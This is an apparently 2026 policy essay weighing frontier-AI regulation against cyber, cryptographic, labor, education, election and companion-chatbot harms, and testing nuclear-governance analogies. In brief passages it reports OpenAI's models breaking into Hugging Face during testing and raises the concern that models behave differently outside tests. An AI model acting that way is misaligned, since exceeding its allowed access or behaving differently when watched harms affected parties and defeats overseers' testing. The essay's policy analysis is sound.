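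OpenAI's proposal from the same month is weaker. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that it would make government testing mandatory but give the testers no power to stop a release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the strength of the rule would depend on how many people CAISI could hire.

Review soon stopped being voluntary. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) covers the October mandate on incidents held by the president's Super Intelligence Force. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does, although the June order expressly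 did not authorize such a requirement. Without a statute, developers got rules that officials could tighten within months, with no vote and no expiry date, rather than unrestricted development.

### The autumn's attacks

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had therefore risen at least sevenfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, though not necessarily all. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure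 around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Misuse is therefore already happening, but the details complicate the case for frontier rules. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, and a safety framework at OpenAI or Anthropic can't stop someone from running another company's model on rented hardware.

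Other attackers used commercial models through illicitly resold accounts. A rule requiring developers to check who their customers are could help here, and it would cost far less than holding back a release.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. A Mythos model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength, which is measured in bits. Halving 128 bits, for instance, reduces the work of an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK was not yet in use, so no one was exposed, and its designers withdrew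 it the next day.

The next discovery involved cryptography in current use. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported on December 5 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms.

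Officials have treated the discovery as serious but not as an emergency for the public. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The two companies also see no immediate threat and say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. The Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

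The companies behaved responsibly without a frontier statute, but the public has only their word, and that of two governments, for how bad the weaknesses are. The models that found the weaknesses were not on sale, so a law that applied only once a model was released would not have covered them. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could too, and it might not tell the government.

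### How long a head start lasts

Holding back a dangerous capability gives defenders time to prepare, but only until somebody else has it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, once estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls 1,000-fold in five years. If a capability costs $1 billion today, its cost after *t* years is then:

$1 billion × 1,000^(−*t*/5)

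The cost falls to $10 million after about 3.3 years, when 1,000^(*t*/5) = 100. A criminal group could plausibly raise that much. After five years the cost is $1 million.

The CNAS estimate is old, and the projected date is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation reports, better algorithms alone would take almost nine years to cut the cost 100-fold. If it doubles every eight months, they would take about four and a half years. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods.

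These calculations apply to attackers who have to train a model themselves. A rival company with $1 billion doesn't have to wait for prices to fall, and a thief who copies the weights skips the training cost. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the leading American ones. So the useful life of a restriction is probably closer to months than to three years, at least for capabilities that open models gain as they improve generally. Anthropic's own tests in June support the shorter estimate, since a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, was among those that could write the disputed exploit.

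A restriction of several months can be long enough to patch most vulnerable software. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, 12.5% are still exposed after three months and 1.6% after six. A seventh month protects only another 0.8% of the original machines, while customers lose as much from that month's delay as from the first. A security restriction therefore suits a time limit, because most of the benefit comes early. A longer restriction also won't help the owners of any machines that will never get a patch.

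The argument is weaker where defense is slow. Replacing the cryptography in old equipment can take years, and the human body can't be patched like software. Time still helps against biological weapons if governments use it to stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines, but a six-month restriction would accomplish very little. Also, only the restriction on a given model should expire quickly. Officials need a lasting power to impose new restrictions, because the next model may find flaws that the last one missed. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach with its short emergency orders, although its threshold of imminent catastrophic risk may be too high for many software flaws.

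The gain from stealing a model also falls over time. In the CNAS example, stealing the weights saves a thief $1 billion on the first day but only $10 million after 3.3 years, so a law could require the strictest protection for new models and relax it as they age. Companies already have good reason to guard such valuable property, but they have less reason to pay for defenses against a foreign intelligence service, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

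### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Trump gave the American lead as his reason for abandoning the May order. His argument holds only if the rules would slow American companies substantially and China is close enough to take advantage. It is stronger if Chinese companies don't face similar burdens.

China is well behind the United States in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take the Chinese site about 14 months if both ran at full capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

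Comparing two sites isn't the same as comparing two countries. The hardware gap may also be narrowing. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the hardware gap, because Chinese developers use their hardware well and can learn from American models' answers.

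A lead of some months is small enough for long delays to matter. If the lead were six months, a 90-day halt to development would use up half of it. But the June order's 30-day window delays only the release, and the developer can keep training its next model during it. The China argument is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a weak one to transparency rules, which barely slow training.

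A small American lead also weakens the security case for restricting releases. If Chinese developers will have the same capability in a few months, holding back an American model gives defenders only those months. Supporters of a restriction need to explain how defenders would use that time.

Chinese developers also face rules. They already have to show that their models refuse forbidden questions, and on October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must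 register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft would let foreigners use a model through a website, app or programming interface, the kind of access that the American directive cut off in June. For 18 days, the United States restricted its leading product more tightly than China proposes to restrict its own. This restriction hurt the American lead more directly than any state transparency law has, and it came from an administration that opposed regulation. China's rules, however, mostly concern political content and control over technology. They show that a country can regulate AI and remain a strong competitor, but not that China would match American limits on catastrophic risk.

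### Open weights

The June directive alarmed companies that publish or depend on open models. On July 24, Microsoft organized an open letter defending those models, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Its main security argument, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), is that closed models aren't automatically safe, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't see when they fail. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a "single point of failure." When the weights are public, many more researchers can look for weaknesses and build safeguards.

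The signatories also defended distillation as an ordinary way to improve models. Anthropic didn't sign. In a reply three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than America's and that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations," but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

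Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The letter is right that open models help defenders, who can run them on private systems without sending sensitive code to another company. It is less convincing about safeguards. The developer of a closed model can add a filter for all users within days, as Anthropic did in June, but the publisher of an open model can't make anyone install an update, and an attacker can remove its safeguards.

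A permanent ban on publishing a model's weights would make little sense if its capabilities will be cheap in a few years. A delay is easier to justify. The developer would first give the model to defenders, then publish the weights once the defenders had patched the worst flaws or similar models were widely available. American law can't impose that delay on a Chinese developer, so the delay would work only for capabilities that American companies reach first.

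## The argument from societal integration

The argument from societal integration is that AI improves faster than institutions can adapt, that people suffer in the meantime, and that society therefore needs more time, better information or temporary limits. Companies can patch most software within months, but schools, courts, employers and families take much longer to change. A school that wants to stop students from handing in AI-written essays may have to redesign its exams, retrain its teachers and win over parents, and by then its students may have a much better model. The argument applies even if no criminal misuses a model and no model malfunctions, because a model that does exactly what an employer wants could still leave a graduate without a first job.

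People who accept this argument draw different policies from it:

- *Slow development.* The government limits how quickly companies can build or release more capable models, which gives every institution more time at once.
- *Regulate uses.* Developers carry on, but anyone who uses AI for certain purposes, such as hiring or sentencing, has extra duties.
- *Strengthen institutions.* The government helps people and organizations adapt. The French Treasury, in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), recommends supporting both the adoption of AI and the workers who have to change occupations because of it.

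A defender of unrestricted development can accept the whole argument and favor stronger institutions, because strengthening them need not impose any duty on AI developers. Only slowing development requires a rule about models in general. The evidence from jobs, schools, elections and medicine therefore matters because it shows both how much harm the lag is doing and which of these policies would help.

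### Jobs for young people

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in the sample each month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

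Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more.

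In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) also found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

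Statistics Canada reached a more skeptical conclusion from labor force surveys covering January 2006 to August 2026. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the agency found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most vulnerable to replacement. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the vulnerable jobs.

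The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. None found widespread job losses, and all found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. They disagree about whether exposed jobs did worse than others, perhaps partly because the Canadian figures include teenagers, while the Stanford study covers only full-time workers and overrepresents large firms. The Bank of Canada's findings were closer to Stanford's. Unemployed people had increasing difficulty getting highly exposed jobs, while departures from those jobs stayed in line with departures from other jobs.

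The American gap also has rival explanations. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* attributes an earlier version of the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries and blame remote work. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that the effect of AI largely disappeared once they separated remote work from exposure to AI.

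Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it persists when they control for remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The question is hard to settle because, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out, jobs that people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate.

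Even if AI caused the fall in young people's employment, a frontier safety law would do little about it. In the Stanford data, employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to help workers. The same model can do both, so limiting models would hold back the helpful uses along with the harmful ones.

Regulating employers is also hard because most of the harm is hiring that never happened. A law can require notice or compensation for a dismissed worker, but nobody can identify the graduate a company would have hired without AI. Subsidized apprenticeships are more practical because they don't require anyone to prove how AI affected hiring. Ritchie and colleagues likewise expect regulators to have only a limited but important role if AI disrupts the labor market.

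### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) equates that gain to more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

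*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's online lessons, with and without an AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Both versions produced similarly small gains, and students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

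The trials used different measures, a math test and a final grade, and their students differed in age and country, so they can't show exactly why one tutor helped and another did harm. They do show that "AI in education" is too broad a target for a rule. A compute threshold would treat all three tutors alike. Schools could instead test a tutor in some classes before giving it to everyone, as they might with a new textbook.

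A school has much less control over what students do at home, where they can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answers. Limiting the school's own tutor wouldn't stop that, but supervised exams would at least show what students had learned without help.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's answers.

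The number of people affected is unknown. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, which is different from asking it where to vote. Still, someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer can't vote later.

Most existing election laws on AI apply to people who distribute misleading material, but a chatbot can give a voter the wrong date without anyone intending to deceive. According to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, more than half of American states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked the laws in Hawaii and California because those laws could also deter parody and satire.

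A rule for the companies that run chatbots would be a good way to address errors about voting, because there are few such companies, the errors are common enough to measure, and election offices know the right answers. For the months before an election, a legislature could set a maximum error rate or require chatbots to send voters to the official website. Either rule would be targeted, outcome-focused and time-bound, and neither would require anyone to slow down model training.

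### Companion services

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters and acted as companions. The company faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and it announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

General law gave the families a way to sue, but only after the deaths. A bankrupt company may also have little money to pay successful plaintiffs. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale created another problem because users had told the chatbots private things. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) covers the states' objections. The company says users' data will move with the service, except for the accounts and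 data of people under 18.

The American frontier laws would not have helped, because they target single catastrophes and don't count separate deaths, however many there are. A companion service also doesn't need a frontier model. A rule about this use, such as an age check or a duty to respond properly to signs of suicidal thinking, would address the problem much more directly. It would have to cover small companies too, so critics could object that compliance costs favor large ones.

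### What limits would cost

AI can also save lives, and slowing it down would delay that benefit. A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group. AI support did not increase false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

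This is a strong argument against unnecessary delay in using AI for screening, but a weak one against frontier rules. Software that reads mammograms is task-specific, so a limit on very large general-purpose models wouldn't stop a hospital from using it, but a badly designed rule on medical uses could. People who want to regulate uses instead of models therefore can't assume that their approach would block fewer benefits.

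Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar trade-off in the courts. For years, American judges have used a program called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing, despite concerns about racial and other biases. Restricting such programs could return the decision to human judges, who have biases of their own.

### Does slow diffusion weaken the case for oversight?

The best-known account of why AI may take decades to transform society is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a superintelligent new species. They argue that an invention has little effect until organizations learn to use it, which takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting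 sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but did much worse in hospitals.

A Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms from early 2026 gives this view some support (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of the firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all firms of that size, had seen productivity gains. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now less adopting AI than turning it into lasting improvements.

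If organizations adopt AI slowly, a law that slows development may give society time it already has. But slow diffusion offers much less protection when individuals can adopt AI on their own. Teenagers can talk to companion chatbots and voters can ask about deadlines without an institution's approval. Accidents during testing don't depend on diffusion at all. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before most organizations could have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is therefore a good reason not to slow AI development for the sake of the labor market, but it leaves the safety argument unanswered.

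Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time," but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and want institutions to reform. They would ask, for example, how to make clinical trials faster and more efficient if the trials delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs. They argue that people who treat existing institutions as fixed often stop at observing that the trials take years.

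Kapoor and colleagues also call for societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with good backups can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. They consider resilience the most neglected defense and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on keeping those models away from attackers. But resilience also takes time to build, so a government that prefers it to regulation still has to protect people until the backups exist.

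A temporary slowdown can't fix a permanent difference in speed between AI development and society's adaptation to it. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year and a school needs five years to adapt to each one. After ten years, the school has adapted to two generations and is eight behind. A one-year pause would leave it seven behind. Halving the pace of development for the whole decade would leave it three behind, but everyone would go without five generations of better models. The school might do better by skipping generations and making changes that work with any model, such as supervised exams.

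### When society has adapted

A time-bound rule based on this argument should end when society has adapted, so lawmakers need a sign they can measure. No single number could cover schools, employers and elections, but each has possible signs of its own:

| Area | Possible sign of adaptation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The employment gap for young people in exposed jobs stays below 5% for a year | Hiring may have fallen everywhere |
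| Schools | Students with AI tutors do at least as well as others on unaided tests | A good average may hide weaker students falling behind |
| Elections | Chatbots get fewer than 1% of voting questions wrong before two elections in a row | Developers may prepare for the test questions |
| Companion services | Testers posing as children rarely get past the safeguards | A rare failure can still be fatal |

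The thresholds are only illustrations, but data for some of these signs already exist. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the Stanford study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues announced a dashboard that will update their main results monthly.

The Canadian figures show how an indicator based on jobs could mislead officials. In 2022, the youth hiring rate in vulnerable jobs was 80% of the rate in jobs with little exposure to AI. By 2026 it was 91%. An official who watched only that ratio would conclude that young workers had adapted well, although they had become less likely to find work in either kind of job. A rule should therefore depend on the absolute hiring rate as well as the ratio.

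A good result may also be due to the rule itself. If chatbots answer voting questions accurately because the law requires it, their accuracy doesn't show that the law is no longer necessary. Lawmakers could test whether a rule is still needed by ending it in stages. For example, a state could stop limiting AI tutors in half of its school districts, chosen at random, and keep the limits in the others for another year. If students in both groups did equally well, the state could safely end the rule everywhere. Rules on frontier models are harder to end in stages, because once a developer releases a model to the public, the districts, employers and families that aren't ready for it have access too.

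## The nuclear analogy

Nobody can safely run a staged trial on the most dangerous AI models, so people look to older technologies for evidence. Those who fear catastrophe often choose nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that Sam Altman suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power plants. In February 2026, Altman proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

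### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy for a policy has four steps:

1. The policy worked for nuclear technology.
2. It worked because nuclear technology has certain features.
3. AI has those features too.
4. A similar policy would therefore probably work for AI.

A critic can deny any of the first three steps, or accept them all and point to another feature of AI that would defeat the policy. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, but the number of similarities matters much less than whether they include the ones that made the policy work for nuclear weapons. For example, both technologies could cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to want inspections of AI but not evidence that inspections would work.

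*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, similarly treats its own precedents only as evidence that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will succeed.

The nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many use nuclear history as a warning or a source of concepts, without proposing to copy it. For instance, if inspectors succeed because uranium is hard to obtain, a researcher can ask what is hard to obtain in AI.

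The nuclear analogy has three versions, which support different policies. Controls on nuclear weapons are a precedent for international inspections and limits on who can buy key materials. The licensing of power plants is a precedent for requiring companies to get government permission before they train or release a model. Nuclear liability law is a precedent for compulsory insurance.

### How governments control nuclear weapons

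In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and every dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, said that America would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. Hatz's review attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and reluctance to give up sovereignty. One study in the review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

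The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a more modest arrangement, has lasted since 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Article III limits the nuclear material and equipment that members can export to countries without IAEA safeguards, so a country that wants reactors has a reason to let inspectors in.

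The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. It compares what governments report with what its inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports and trade data. Much of the work is accounting:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = unaccounted material

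If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 207 kg, then 3 kg is missing. Measurement error could explain the gap, but the IAEA considers about 8 kg enough for a bomb, so inspectors would want to know whether it does.

CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) presents the result as a success, since 32 countries operate nuclear power plants and only nine have nuclear weapons. That is a good record, though alliances and the expense of a weapons program probably also kept some countries from building weapons. The treaty binds only countries that join it, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

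Inspectors also need continuing access. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one inspection in June, it had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

### What AI has in place of uranium

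| | Scarcity | Detectability | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Few countries can make them | Radioactive, and production needs specialized plants | Impossible; someone must make every kilogram |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few companies can make them | One chip is easy to hide, but a large data center isn't | Impossible; someone must make every chip |
| Model weights | Scarce only while the developer keeps them secret | Very hard to detect once they leave the company | Almost free |
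| Knowledge of how to train models | Spreads through papers and employees | Very hard to detect | Almost free |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear goods, and Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they may be easier to control. Each type of nuclear equipment under multilateral export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training run possible by 2030 might use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, so it would be hard to hide. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies.

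AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that chips aren't scarce the way plutonium is. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need. Belfield accepts that controls on chips would make much less sense if algorithms improved enough. The two positions are compatible, since concentrated production can give governments considerable influence for some years even though each improvement in efficiency weakens that influence.

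The analogy fits model weights even less well. The IAEA's accounting works because a thief who takes 3 kg of plutonium leaves 3 kg less behind. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so neither an inventory of the weights nor an accurate count of the data center's chips would show that a copy had been taken.

Nuclear inspectors can also tell peaceful material from the kind used in bombs. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Klyman and Piliero point out that no comparable line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. A compute threshold is only a little like an enrichment limit, because nothing physical happens to a model at 10^26 operations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA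 for AI" could therefore copy the agency's form without the "epistemic foundation" that lets inspectors know what they have found.

### Proposals for an international AI agency

Belfield's proposed agency would set standards for frontier models, check that companies follow them and help spread the benefits. A separate agreement, modeled on Article III of the NPT, would deny advanced chips to countries that didn't meet the agency's standards, using chips as an incentive the way the nuclear regime uses reactors. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. This would leave out the main competitor, and Beijing might see the arrangement much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan.

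Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose a weaker agency with broader membership. It would support shared testing standards, collect evidence and help governments that lack expertise, but it wouldn't license every model. Willing countries could start without waiting for the United States and China. Their plan is easier to achieve than Belfield's, but an agency without inspections would resemble a scientific advisory body more than the IAEA.

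OpenAI's position has moved between these models. In May it backed a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July, Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). On November 24, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to agree on a worldwide framework. But in March, Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) observed that Washington opposes formal global governance of AI, though it may accept voluntary cooperation.

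Some of the IAEA's methods could be applied to AI before an international AI agency exists. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of them. Independent researchers could soon build a public database of model releases, incidents and chip shipments, like the one IAEA analysts use for nuclear news. Extra voluntary reporting by companies is somewhat less feasible. Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as unrealistic for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

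Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

AI Frontiers concludes that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from better options. It favors adapting existing institutions, such as standards bodies and the agencies that oversee aviation and medicines. That is good advice for most uses of AI, but those institutions can do little about the theft of model weights or a dangerous training run in another country. The IAEA remains a useful precedent for tracking chips and large data centers, but a poor one for controlling models that already exist.

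### Licensing nuclear power plants

With power plants, the main danger is instead an accident. An American company can't build a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed its design, site and emergency plans. Companies originally needed a permit to build a plant and a separate license to run it, so they could spend billions before learning whether they could run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local officials wouldn't take part in evacuation planning. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined license that covers both.

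A license to train a frontier model and another to release it would create a similar risk. Belfield suggests starting with a risk assessment before training, perhaps followed later by mandatory approval. The company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do in many countries.

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of death from cancer. The NRC also uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or 10^-4 per reactor-year. If all 94 American reactors exactly met that benchmark, the expected number of accidents each year would be:

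94 × 10^-4 = 0.0094

This is about one accident every 106 years. Core damage doesn't always harm the public, because the containment building may hold most of the radioactive material, as it did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when part of a core melted.

Engineers estimate these probabilities by multiplying the chances of each step toward an accident. Suppose a reactor has a 4% chance each year of losing outside power. It has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and operators have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time. If the failures are independent, the annual chance of core damage is:

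0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

That probability is a tenth of the benchmark. But if both generators are in the same basement, the second adds no protection against a flood that would stop them both. With a 5% chance that they fail together, the annual probability rises to 1 in 5,000, twice the benchmark. This kind of failure happened at Fukushima in 2011, when the tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators.

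The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American benchmark. Because the reactors differed in design and regulation, the figure isn't a fair estimate for any one plant, but regulators can compare it with their calculations.

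Frontier AI has no such record, and test results are a poor substitute if models behave differently outside tests. Several safeguards built on the same model might also fail together, as generators in one basement can. The analogy therefore supports requiring companies to explain how an accident could happen and which safeguards would have to fail, but not asking a regulator to certify a numerical level of risk.

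### Did regulation make American reactors uneconomic?

Opponents of licensing draw a different lesson from nuclear power. In 1973 the government expected reactors to supply more than half of America's electricity by 2000, but they supplied only about a fifth. After 1978, no company started building a new plant until 2013. If safety rules caused this, they may have led to more deaths from air pollution by prolonging the use of coal.

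Some evidence supports that account. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in 1990 that stricter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. The NRC often changed its requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work.

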